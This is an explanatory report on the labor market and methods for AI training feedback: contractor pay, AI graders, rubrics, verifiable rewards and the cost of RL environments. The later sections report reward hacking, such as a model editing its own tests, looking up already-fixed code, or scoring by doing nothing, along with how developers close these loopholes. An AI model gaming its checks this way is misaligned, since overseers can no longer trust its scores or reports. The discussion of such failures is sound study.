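- **Doctorates.** Handshake paid people with PhDs between $60 and $100 an hour in June 2025, compared with $23 for a teaching assistantship, according to TBPN Digest's *Handshake CEO Garrett Lord* (2025).
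- **Bankers.** OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, as Bloomberg found and PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* repeats.
- **Engineers, physicists and lawyers.** Advertisements that Bloomberg collected in October 2026 offered up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and as much as $400 for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS. A Prolific advertisement for lawyers stops at $150.
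- **Executives.** Surge offered up to $1,000 an hour for startup chief executives and partners in venture capital firms, again according to Bloomberg, in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's website listed average contractor pay of $86 an hour. If contractors receive two-thirds of what customers pay, customers pay about $129 an hour.

These rates are far above what crowd workers earned, mostly because developers are hiring different people. Pay for the same kind of work has tended to fall where it can be tracked over time. In late 2025 Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people and cut pay on its Meta labeling work from $21 an hour to $16, according to AI Productivity.

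Experts have also had their pay cut. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a magazine feature, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Almost all of those who worked for Mercor said that as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay dropped. One writer, Katya, joined a project that paid $8 an hour less than an earlier one for nearly identical work, plus the added task of finding requests the model would fail.

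The fall in experts' pay is a little surprising, because experts should be the hardest workers to replace. The feature attributes it to a plentiful supply of them. Hiring in the United States was at its lowest in decades, apart from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. On Handshake's site, job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Developers may be buying more expert work than ever without having to raise pay, at least in fields where many qualified people need the money.

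### Hours and job security

Mercor's figures allow a rough estimate of hours. In January 2026 the company was paying out about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, this buys about 23,000 hours a day, or 163,000 a week, the equivalent of some 4,000 full-time jobs. About 30,000 professionals work on the platform each week, by Mercor's count in the translated feature, so the average would be between five and six hours each. By June, revenue had grown enough to pay for about 7,500 full-time jobs on the same assumptions. (If the $86 is an average of advertised rates and most of the work is in the cheaper jobs, the true number of hours is higher.)

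Contractors differ widely around that low average. Fortune reports that some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, so a good many must be doing almost nothing. Foody says Mercor's network now has more than five million experts. If the number working each week has tripled since it was put at 30,000, fewer than 2% of those experts work in a given week.

Workers' accounts suggest that the hours are hard to plan around. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week but provided 10 hours a week for two weeks, about an eighth of the promised work. Another screenwriter spent five weeks hearing that a paused project was about to restart. These workers chose to talk to journalists or write about their work, so we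 can't tell from their accounts how common such treatment is, but the same complaints come up across several projects.

We would also expect short projects if developers need new judgments mainly where a model is still weak. According to an excerpt on Longreads from the original English feature, the number of people doing data work may keep rising while each gig lasts only until machines can mimic the work. Total demand could therefore be growing steadily while very few people get a stable job from it.

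Official hours leave out some of the work. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, reports that many contractors in Europe and the United States are not paid for training, meetings or breaks. Mercor tracks its contractors' time with monitoring software. One writer, Chris, turned it off while reading instructions to look faster. When he exceeded the time limit for a task, he turned it off again and finished without pay.

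Tight time limits can also affect what customers receive. A retail expert had to write problems that a model could not solve, and her time limit for each fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Mercor's customers pay for verified human expertise, and the company forbids contractors to use AI. But she switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her problems so that the chatbots could not answer them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI.

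## AI feedback as a substitute for human judgment

The retail expert's customer paid for human expertise and got some of a chatbot's. Developers can also buy a model's judgments openly, often for a few cents each. The case that this will shrink demand for human feedback goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI model can judge answers as well as the people who judge them now.
2. It costs far less.
3. Its mistakes don't build up when another model trains on its judgments.
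4. So developers will switch to AI feedback and buy much less from people.

The claim about cost is clearly true. On many tasks, AI models now judge as well as the people they would replace. Whether their mistakes build up depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. The conclusion goes too far, because AI graders still rely on principles, rubrics and checks that people mostly supply, though AI is starting to take over some of that work.

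### Principles instead of labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed a whole category of human labels. Anthropic had been paying crowdworkers to compare a chatbot's answers for harmlessness. The researchers replaced those comparisons with 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution. One of them tells the grader to pick the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. (Who should write such principles is a question about values more than about labor.)

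Training began with a chatbot that had learned only to be helpful. The researchers gave it prompts designed to provoke bad answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The chatbot answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers.

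Next, this newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A grader model read both answers and one of the principles, then gave the probability that each answer was better. The researchers trained the reward model on these probabilities, so a 60–40 judgment had less influence than a 95–5 one. They then used the reward model as in ordinary RLHF.

The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the comparisons. They also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models. In those tests, crowdworkers found the chatbot trained with this reward model less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels.

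Part of the reason is that the human labels were flawed. Crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive answers, so the older chatbot learned to dodge sensitive questions. To fix this with human labels, Anthropic would have had to write new instructions and pay for the comparisons again. With AI labels, the researchers could reword a principle and rerun the grader. After too much training, the new chatbot became preachy and told all sorts of users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

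### AI preferences against human ones

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Bai and colleagues had not done. The Google researchers trained pairs of models by nearly the same method, with one model in each pair trained on human preference judgments and the other on judgments from PaLM 2, a Google language model. Human evaluators then compared the models' outputs.

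The researchers showed PaLM 2 two answers, asked it to explain which was better, and used the probability it gave to each as its judgment. They asked twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of order. The smallest version of PaLM 2 favored the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
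|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

Adjusting for length matters because training made the summaries longer, and evaluators tend to prefer longer answers. The adjustment removed more than half of the apparent improvement, measured from 50%, which would mean no preference. AI and human feedback performed about equally well with or without the adjustment.

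Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost 67 cents and an AI label 6 cents at GPT-4's prices at the time, a gap of about elevenfold. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used in 2026, the gap is roughly a hundredfold, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose.

Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% for summaries, and 68% against 76% for helpful dialogue), yet the final models were equally good. Lee and colleagues point out that the human labels used for training and for this test came from the same source. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore have come from learning those labelers' habits, which wouldn't help a model please anyone else.

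### Grading by rubric

These experiments concern ordinary preference judgments, which crowdworkers used to make. The newer market is for expert judgment, so AI graders have to match experts too.

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known test of this in medicine. Physicians from 60 countries wrote its roughly 48,000 grading criteria, which cover 5,000 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. An answer might gain 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, decides which criteria an answer meets.

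*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) rechecked this grader on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. It measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying the criteria an answer meets and a score for identifying those it doesn't. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other.

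*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark from Alibaba, is a larger and more recent test with similar results. Two groups of physicians made the same 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, and agreement between the groups averaged 0.772. GPT-5.1's agreement with the physicians averaged 0.759, and that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller Alibaba model, was 0.777. After training on about 52,000 decisions by physicians, Qwen3-8B reached 0.826.

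GPT-5.1 was also consistently stricter than the physicians. It marked 37% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. Uniform strictness might do little harm in training, because reinforcement learning depends mostly on which answers score higher than others. But it would matter a lot to a hospital that wanted to know how good a model's advice was.

Rubrics can also supply the reward for training, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the simplest version, a grader checks each criterion separately and the reward is

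$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common pitfalls 0.9. One question, about treating a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, had two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. Suppose an answer meets both essential criteria and two of the important ones, but never explains why the doctor should correct the acidity only partially at first, and misses the optional criterion and the pitfall as well. It gets 3.4 out of 5.3, or 0.64.

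This kind of grading requires many decisions. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 medical questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and their model wrote 16 answers to each question. Checking every criterion for every answer once would take about 2.4 million decisions. If a physician needed 30 seconds for each (a guess), that would be 20,000 hours of work, or $2.6 million at the $129 an hour that Mercor's customers seem to pay. Nobody would have bought that much physician time to train a small research model. Most AI grading therefore doesn't replace any human work. The reward models of 2017 similarly scored millions of steps that no person would have watched.

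AI graders are also used in fields that already have automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalize bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is correct.

### Who writes the rubric?

Developers now spend heavily on rubrics, so the bigger threat to demand for human feedback is that AI will write those too. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluating it on 1,000 others. The grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which had worked better than adding up the weights of individual criteria.

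| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI grader with no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than AI-written ones, even on a test that used physicians' rubrics. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells human data and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

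In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, only 0.6 points below one trained with physicians' rubrics. This small gap seems to weaken their conclusion that expert guidance is still crucial, which they based on AI-written rubrics doing worse without a reference answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would presumably write better rubrics.

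An experiment on tutoring suggests the opposite. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a far newer model, to improve instructions for classifying what math tutors say to their students. Without help from experts, the model's revisions changed the graders' accuracy from 53.4% to 53.1%.

The two cases probably differ because medical guidelines are published and models have been trained on them, while the tutoring categories came from two education researchers who were still working out where one category ended and the next began. No amount of general ability would be enough for a model to predict how those two would classify a borderline case. If this is right, AI will take over rubric-writing first in fields with good textbooks, and demand for human feedback will last longest where standards are local, new or unwritten.

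### Do the mistakes build up?

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. The distinction between noise and bias matters more than the overall error rate.

An AI grader that makes fewer mistakes than people could still produce a worse chatbot if its mistakes are systematic. Suppose people pick the worse answer 30% of the time, at random. Out of 1,000 comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one with an invented citation, about 700 will favor the correct answer, so the reward model learns to score it higher. Now suppose an AI grader is wrong only 5% of the time, but always prefers the answer with the invented citation. The reward model learns to reward invented citations, and the chatbot learns to produce them.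 More human labels would make the first reward model more accurate, while more AI labels would only reinforce the second one's error.

Of course, human feedback isn't really free of bias. Anthropic's crowdworkers shared a taste for evasive answers, and their chatbot learned it.

AI graders may also favor answers from their own family of models or in their own style. GPT-5.1, for example, gave the top score in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark to GPT-5.2, also from OpenAI, by five points over the runner-up. GPT-5.2 might simply have been the best. When the researchers regraded the answers with their own Qwen judge, four of the top five models stayed in the top five, so any favoritism probably didn't distort the ranking much. Their physicians graded answers from the same 11 models, so comparing the physicians' scores with GPT-5.1's would be a better test. To limit favoritism, developers can also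 use graders from several companies, or narrow criteria that leave little room for taste, such as whether an answer mentions antibiotics.

The grader and the trained model may also share blind spots. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used the same model as both the grader and the starting point for training, and people still preferred the trained version to the baseline 66% of the time. So a model can improve by grading itself, at least at helpful conversation, presumably because it can recognize better answers than it usually writes. The experiment doesn't show that a model can correct mistakes it fails to recognize.

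Gunjal and colleagues' medical results are less reassuring, because GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing. If their model learned to get higher scores from GPT-4o mini without giving better medical advice, its test results would still have improved. Their science models also improved on multiple-choice questions with known answers, which a grader's biases can't affect much, but the medical models had no equivalent check.

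### Agreement is not accuracy

A grader that agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other might grade better than a physician. Suppose each physician is right about 80% of criteria and makes mistakes independently. Two physicians will then both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. A grader that is right 85% of the time will agree with a physician 71% of the time, and even a perfect grader will agree only 80% of the time.

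Choosing AI graders by how often they agree with human experts penalizes any grader that is better than the consensus. If nine out of ten physicians hold the same outdated belief about a drug, a grader that repeats it agrees with 90% of them on that point, and a grader that gives the correct answer agrees with 10%. A developer that picks graders this way may be stuck with graders of roughly human quality without noticing.

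In some fields, people agree so little that an AI grader has hardly any consensus to match. For *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders rate how intimate people's messages to AI companions were, and the coders agreed on only 34.8% of the messages. The researchers then tuned a grader's instructions to each coder's labels. The grader tuned to the first coder agreed with that coder 75% of the time and with the second 41% of the time. The grader tuned to the second coder agreed with that coder 71% of the time and with the first 51% of the time. The test had just 35 messages, but the gaps are large. They suggest that an AI grader can cheaply copy either coder, but a person still has to decide which one it should copy.

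### What developers have done

Developers keep their mix of human and AI preference data private, so the best evidence is their spending, which suggests a partial switch to AI feedback. Simple labeling has shrunk at companies such as Appen, as we would expect if AI were replacing human judgment, but spending on experts has grown even as AI feedback became very cheap. If cheap AI feedback reduced demand for all kinds of human judgment, we would expect total spending to have fallen by now.

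### Sending people the difficult cases

Developers can combine AI and human feedback on the same task. In an approach called routing, AI models judge every case, and developers pay people to judge only the cases where human judgment would help most.

He and colleagues used disagreement between models to find those cases. Six models from different companies sorted 6,595 remarks by math tutors into 30 categories. For each remark, the researchers calculated

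$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose category $c$. If all six agree, $D$ is 0. A five-to-one split gives 0.25, an even split between two categories gives 0.39, and six different answers give 1.

The researchers selected 120 disputed remarks that covered many different confusions. Without seeing the models' choices, two experts classified 60 each and explained their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol used the explanations to rewrite the instructions. The six models then applied the new instructions to 4,032 remarks for which the experts had already agreed on an answer.

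| Instructions | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| AI revision without experts | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the AI's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the AI's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts explained disputed cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

The cut in expert labor was smaller than 99%, because the 300 hours included labeling the test data, and the experts explained the disputed cases only after spending six months learning the subject. The result also comes from only two experts on one project. Still, even a tenfold saving would sharply reduce demand on tasks like this one. The poor result from editing is also useful to know, because having experts check an AI's draft sounds like the obvious way to save their time.

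Routing by disagreement can miss errors because models sometimes agree on a wrong answer. With the early instructions, even the ten categories with the least disagreement had an average F1 of only 0.66 against the experts' answers. A developer that showed people only disputed cases would miss many of these mistakes, so it also needs to have people check some cases at random.

### How many answers do people need to check?

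Suppose an AI grader marks a million answers and experts check a random sample of 1,000. They find that the grader was wrong about 100 of them, an error rate of 10%. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.019$$

so the true error rate is probably between 8% and 12%. The number of answers that the grader marked doesn't appear in the formula. A sample of 1,000 would be just as informative about a billion answers, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a bigger country. Human checking could shrink from 0.1% of the total to 0.0001% without any loss of precision.

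Agnoli and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They used an AI classifier to check whether the cited web pages supported 12,175 statements in Google's AI-written health summaries, and they coded 100 statements by hand. The classifier disagreed with the human coders on 19 of the 100, rejecting 16 that the coders thought were supported. The researchers used this comparison to correct the overall result, and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements. With only 100 statements coded by hand, the margin of error on the classifier's 19% error rate is nearly 8 percentage points either way.

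This all depends on the experts being right. Suppose the grader's true error rate is 2%, the gold labels are wrong 10% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. They will disagree about

$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 11.6\%$$

of the time, and the grader will look almost six times worse than it is. If the developer then halves the grader's error rate to 1%, disagreement drops only to 10.8%, a change too small to detect with 1,000 labels. If instead the grader makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts, it will appear to be perfect. More labels of the same quality don't help with either problem. As graders improve, developers need gold labels that are better than the grader, and each of those takes more time or a better expert.

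The result also goes out of date when the answers change. Suppose a grader is wrong about 5% of ordinary answers and 60% of answers with invented citations. If invented citations appear in 1% of answers, the grader's overall error rate is about 5.6%. Training against this grader rewards invented citations, so they might spread to 30% of answers. The same grader's error rate would then be 21.5%. Makrehchi lists detecting this sort of drift among the jobs people will keep. A developer would need a new sample for each important new model, and perhaps several during training.

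Measuring how often a grader misses rare but serious mistakes takes much larger samples. If experts check 1,000 answers and find no dangerous advice that the grader missed, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no misses.

Suppose a developer tests 100 skills for each of six models a year, with 1,000 gold labels per skill. It would need 600,000 labels a year, however many answers its AI graders mark. At ten minutes a label and $129 an hour, these would cost about $13 million, or 1.3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on experts and environments in 2025. If each label took four hours, the cost would be about $310 million.

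## Automatic checks as a substitute, and the people who write them

Some tasks need neither graders nor gold labels, because a verifiable reward, such as a unit test, can score every attempt. But somebody has to write the task and the check first. Whether demand for human feedback falls depends on how much work that takes and whether AI can do it.

### Learning from passes and fails

The best-documented example of this kind of training is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had the model write a group of answers to each question. A program then gave each answer a reward. In mathematics this was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. The method compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage,

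$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and solves it twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two correct attempts. If it solves the problem all eight times or fails all eight times, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

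If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts is wasted because they all pass or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Pass rate | Wasted groups, 8 attempts | Wasted groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Developers' requests fit this arithmetic. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments. Several wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of around 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

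Tasks become less useful as models learn them, so a better model needs new ones. This is probably the most direct way that AI progress creates demand for human work, at least as long as people write the tasks.

### What DeepSeek still needed from people

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, using no human demonstrations of reasoning in post-training. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Guo and colleagues believe the key lies in hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power, "not in large-scale human annotation".

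The hard questions mostly came from people, though. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, lists about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Many were exam or competition problems that people had already written for other reasons. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to tell whether a proof was correct.

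The researchers also used old human work to build some of the checks. Programming contests don't publish their test cases, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The researchers threw out any test that failed contestants' correct programs, then picked tests that caught incorrect ones.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the final R1, annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more conversational style. A model imitated their examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The last stage of training added 66,000 general prompts, such as requests for creative writing, which reward models scored. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat answers, R1's score rose from 62% to 88% in this stage, whereas an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks had moved it only from 50% to 56%.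 Automatic checks had done little for the qualities that users notice in ordinary conversation. (The extra feedback need not have been human, since the preprint includes instructions for an AI judge to compare pairs of answers.)

Where the team had no reliable score, it used human annotation to create demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps to limit reward hacking.

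### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that data from models' own experience will eventually dwarf the human data used in today's systems. They say developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. They also object to human ratings in principle, because raters judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so a model that learns from their ratings can't discover a strategy that they underrate. They propose rewarding models with signals from the world instead, such as heart rate for a fitness assistant or exam results for a language tutor.

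The main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form that software can check. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through trial and error.

The argument about the ceiling is convincing for proofs and board games, where the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is weaker for the fitness assistant, because resting heart rate takes weeks to respond to advice and also changes for many other reasons. Exam results arrive faster, but they depend on people to set and mark the exam.

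Silver and Sutton also expect people to give feedback. Users would report whether a cake tasted good or how tired they felt after exercise, and the system would use their satisfaction to adjust the reward over time, so that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". Users would not be paid for these reports, so there could be plenty of human feedback but very few paid raters.

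A thousandfold reduction in human input per attempt does not necessarily reduce total demand. The reward models of 2017 achieved a similar reduction, and developers went on to buy far more human comparisons than before.

### The price of a task

Barber and Denain's report is the best public source on what tasks and environments cost. They collected their figures around the start of 2026. Their price for a simple website copy comes from either Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) or earlier reporting by the same firm.

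| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One task and its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| A copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | $2,400 |

At Mercor's rate of about $129 an hour, the whole price of an ordinary task would buy between 1.6 and 15.5 hours of expert time. But much of that money doesn't buy human feedback, because copying a website is mostly ordinary programming.

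Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimated the computing figure. One way to reach it is to assume that a model practices each task in five rounds of 64 attempts, and that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That is 320 attempts at $7.50 each, or $2,400 per task.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), Mechanize's case for expensive tasks, describes a choice between a few carefully made tasks and many generated ones that teach less. Including compute, a $200 task costs $2,600 to use and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The $2,000 task has ten times the price but only 1.7 times the total cost, so it is worth buying if it teaches the model at least 1.7 times as much.

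This depends heavily on the $2,400 figure. If an attempt cost 50 cents, the computing for each task would cost $160, and the model would have to learn six times as much from the expensive task. The case for expensive tasks therefore weakens as computing gets cheaper and strengthens as attempts get longer.

Developers can also test a task by having the model attempt it before they train on it. Eight attempts would cost $60 and expose most of the tasks that are far too easy. They wouldn't distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one, because a model with a 3% pass rate fails all eight attempts 78% of the time. Even 64 attempts would all fail 14% of the time. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate is acceptable if a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. That check takes more human work, especially on the hardest tasks.

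Several interviewees said quality control is the main constraint on growth. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but much harder to manage. A researcher worried about contractors who quietly use chatbots, as the retail expert on Mercor did. Another complained that many website copies are too buggy to use for training. A developer that buys 10,000 tasks is therefore also paying people to check the contractors' work.

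Some of this work can be reused. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. It can reuse these for years on later models. Five hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, or about 1% of OpenAI's expected spending on experts and environments in 2025. Sellers can also offer the same task to several developers, and charge four or five times as much for an exclusive deal. But each developer still needs new tasks once its model has mastered the old ones.

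### Contractors or full-time specialists?

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, argue that piecework was good enough to teach early chatbots the basics but is now outdated. To replace an infrastructure engineer, a model would have to learn to build systems that keep running when a part fails, resist attacks and cope with sudden growth. They write that building an environment to test all this takes months of sustained attention, so it needs full-time specialists rather than contractors who work on it for a few hours.

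Mechanize sells environments, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Still, the argument is plausible for long tasks, since a contractor working five hours a week would need 40 weeks to complete 200 hours of work.

The evidence is mixed. Kourabi and Patel report that expert contracts typically last at least three months and can be full time, and that OpenAI is building its own data team. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers had brought substantially more of this work in-house. But Mercor's revenue has grown quickly while its contractors seem to average only five or six hours a week. Perhaps a stable core of engineers builds and maintains environments, and contractors supply specialist knowledge in short bursts.

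### Repairing what models exploit

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In one common failure, a model given a coding task from a real project's history looks up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Somebody has to notice the trick, close the loophole and run the task again to see what the model tries next. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

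Anthropic went through a similar process after Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited its own tests. Patel and AJ report that the company greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving environments, clarifying rewards and monitoring the model more actively.

Some loopholes let a model score points by doing nothing. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to build and repair web pages. In one type of task, the model had to make a page designed for desktop computers work on every screen size. It could earn 0.48 out of 1 by leaving the page untouched, because everything that had worked on the desktop still did. The researchers had set a limit of 0.4 on the score for doing nothing, which two other types of task also exceeded. They responded by changing what the score counted.

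They also automated part of the search for exploits. If the AI judges' scores for a type of task kept rising while scores from experts or a separate judge stayed flat, the system withdrew the task until a person had reviewed it.

Better models could increase or reduce this repair work. Barber and Denain note that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, and AI can help look for loopholes. But a more capable model can also find loopholes that a weaker one missed, so old environments may need to be checked again. Either way, as with rubrics, the hours of repair depend on the number of environments and how often they fail, not on the number of attempts.

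### Law and design

Automatic checks are of limited use in law. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a lawyer's arguments have to be cogent and ultimately win in court. A script can confirm that a brief cites a real case, but deciding whether the case helps the client takes legal judgment.

For fields like this, Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design the tasks, write the expected solutions, decide what to reward and sometimes grade the answers. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models write them.

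Design lies somewhere between mathematics and law, because software can measure parts of it. Choubey and colleagues began with 16 measurements, such as text contrast and regular spacing, and ten rubric categories for AI judges, such as typography. They didn't assume that any of these captured good design. A score could enter the reward only if it met four conditions:

- It agreed with expert designers about which of two pages was better at least 85% of the time.
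- It usually fell when the researchers damaged a page and recovered when they repaired it.
- It preferred a page built to exploit it over one that experts liked in no more than 20% of cases.
- It gave nearly the same result when they repeated it.

Only seven of the 16 measurements and six of the ten rubric categories passed. Contrast and spacing did well, but alignment and color choice did not. The team did not properly test artistic direction because it had only 240 pairs of pages with expert judgments. It had calculated that it needed 385 pairs per category to measure agreement to within 5 percentage points.

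The researchers used the designers' choices to decide which automatic scores to trust and later as the final test, but never as part of the reward. In 400 comparisons on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's 60% of the time. The trained model's pages were also slightly more alike than the original's, partly because 80% of the reward for artistic tasks came from AI judges that favored fairly conventional designs.

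In all, the team planned 1,600 expert comparisons for testing. At three minutes each (a guess), these would take 80 hours. That is little work for a whole field, though it produced only a modest improvement in a 4-billion-parameter model that makes landing pages. Teaching artistic direction as well would take more of the designers' time.

### Can AI write the tasks?

Automatic task creation has gone furthest in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that starts with 450,000 changes to open-source code. A model works out how to install each project, and software runs the tests before and after the change. The pipeline keeps a change only if at least one test failed before it, every such test passed afterward and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original changes. Programmers had written the fixes and tests in the course of their own work, so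 the pipeline reuses human effort that no AI developer paid for. Kourabi and Patel also believe that buyers acquire defunct startups for their private code.

Models can also plant bugs in working programs. Breaking something is usually easier than fixing it, so a model may be able to create tasks it can't yet solve. Choubey and colleagues used the same idea, damaging good web pages in controlled ways and asking their model to repair them.

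Other work tries to automate the whole process. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model writes ten tasks for each scenario, then the database, the tools and the checking code, and corrects environments that fail. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) uses one AI agent to generate environments and another to validate them, and discards a task after three failed retries. *ReSyn* (2026) generates reasoning puzzles from a few keywords and pairs each puzzle with a checker written in code. It reports that training with these checkers gave a 14% relative improvement over training on model-written solutions.

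*AutoGym* (2026) observes that when a model writes a task in one pass, the wording is often convoluted but the task is easy for models of similar ability. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) lists three problems in generating tasks: making sure the task is possible, making it hard enough and making its checker reliable.

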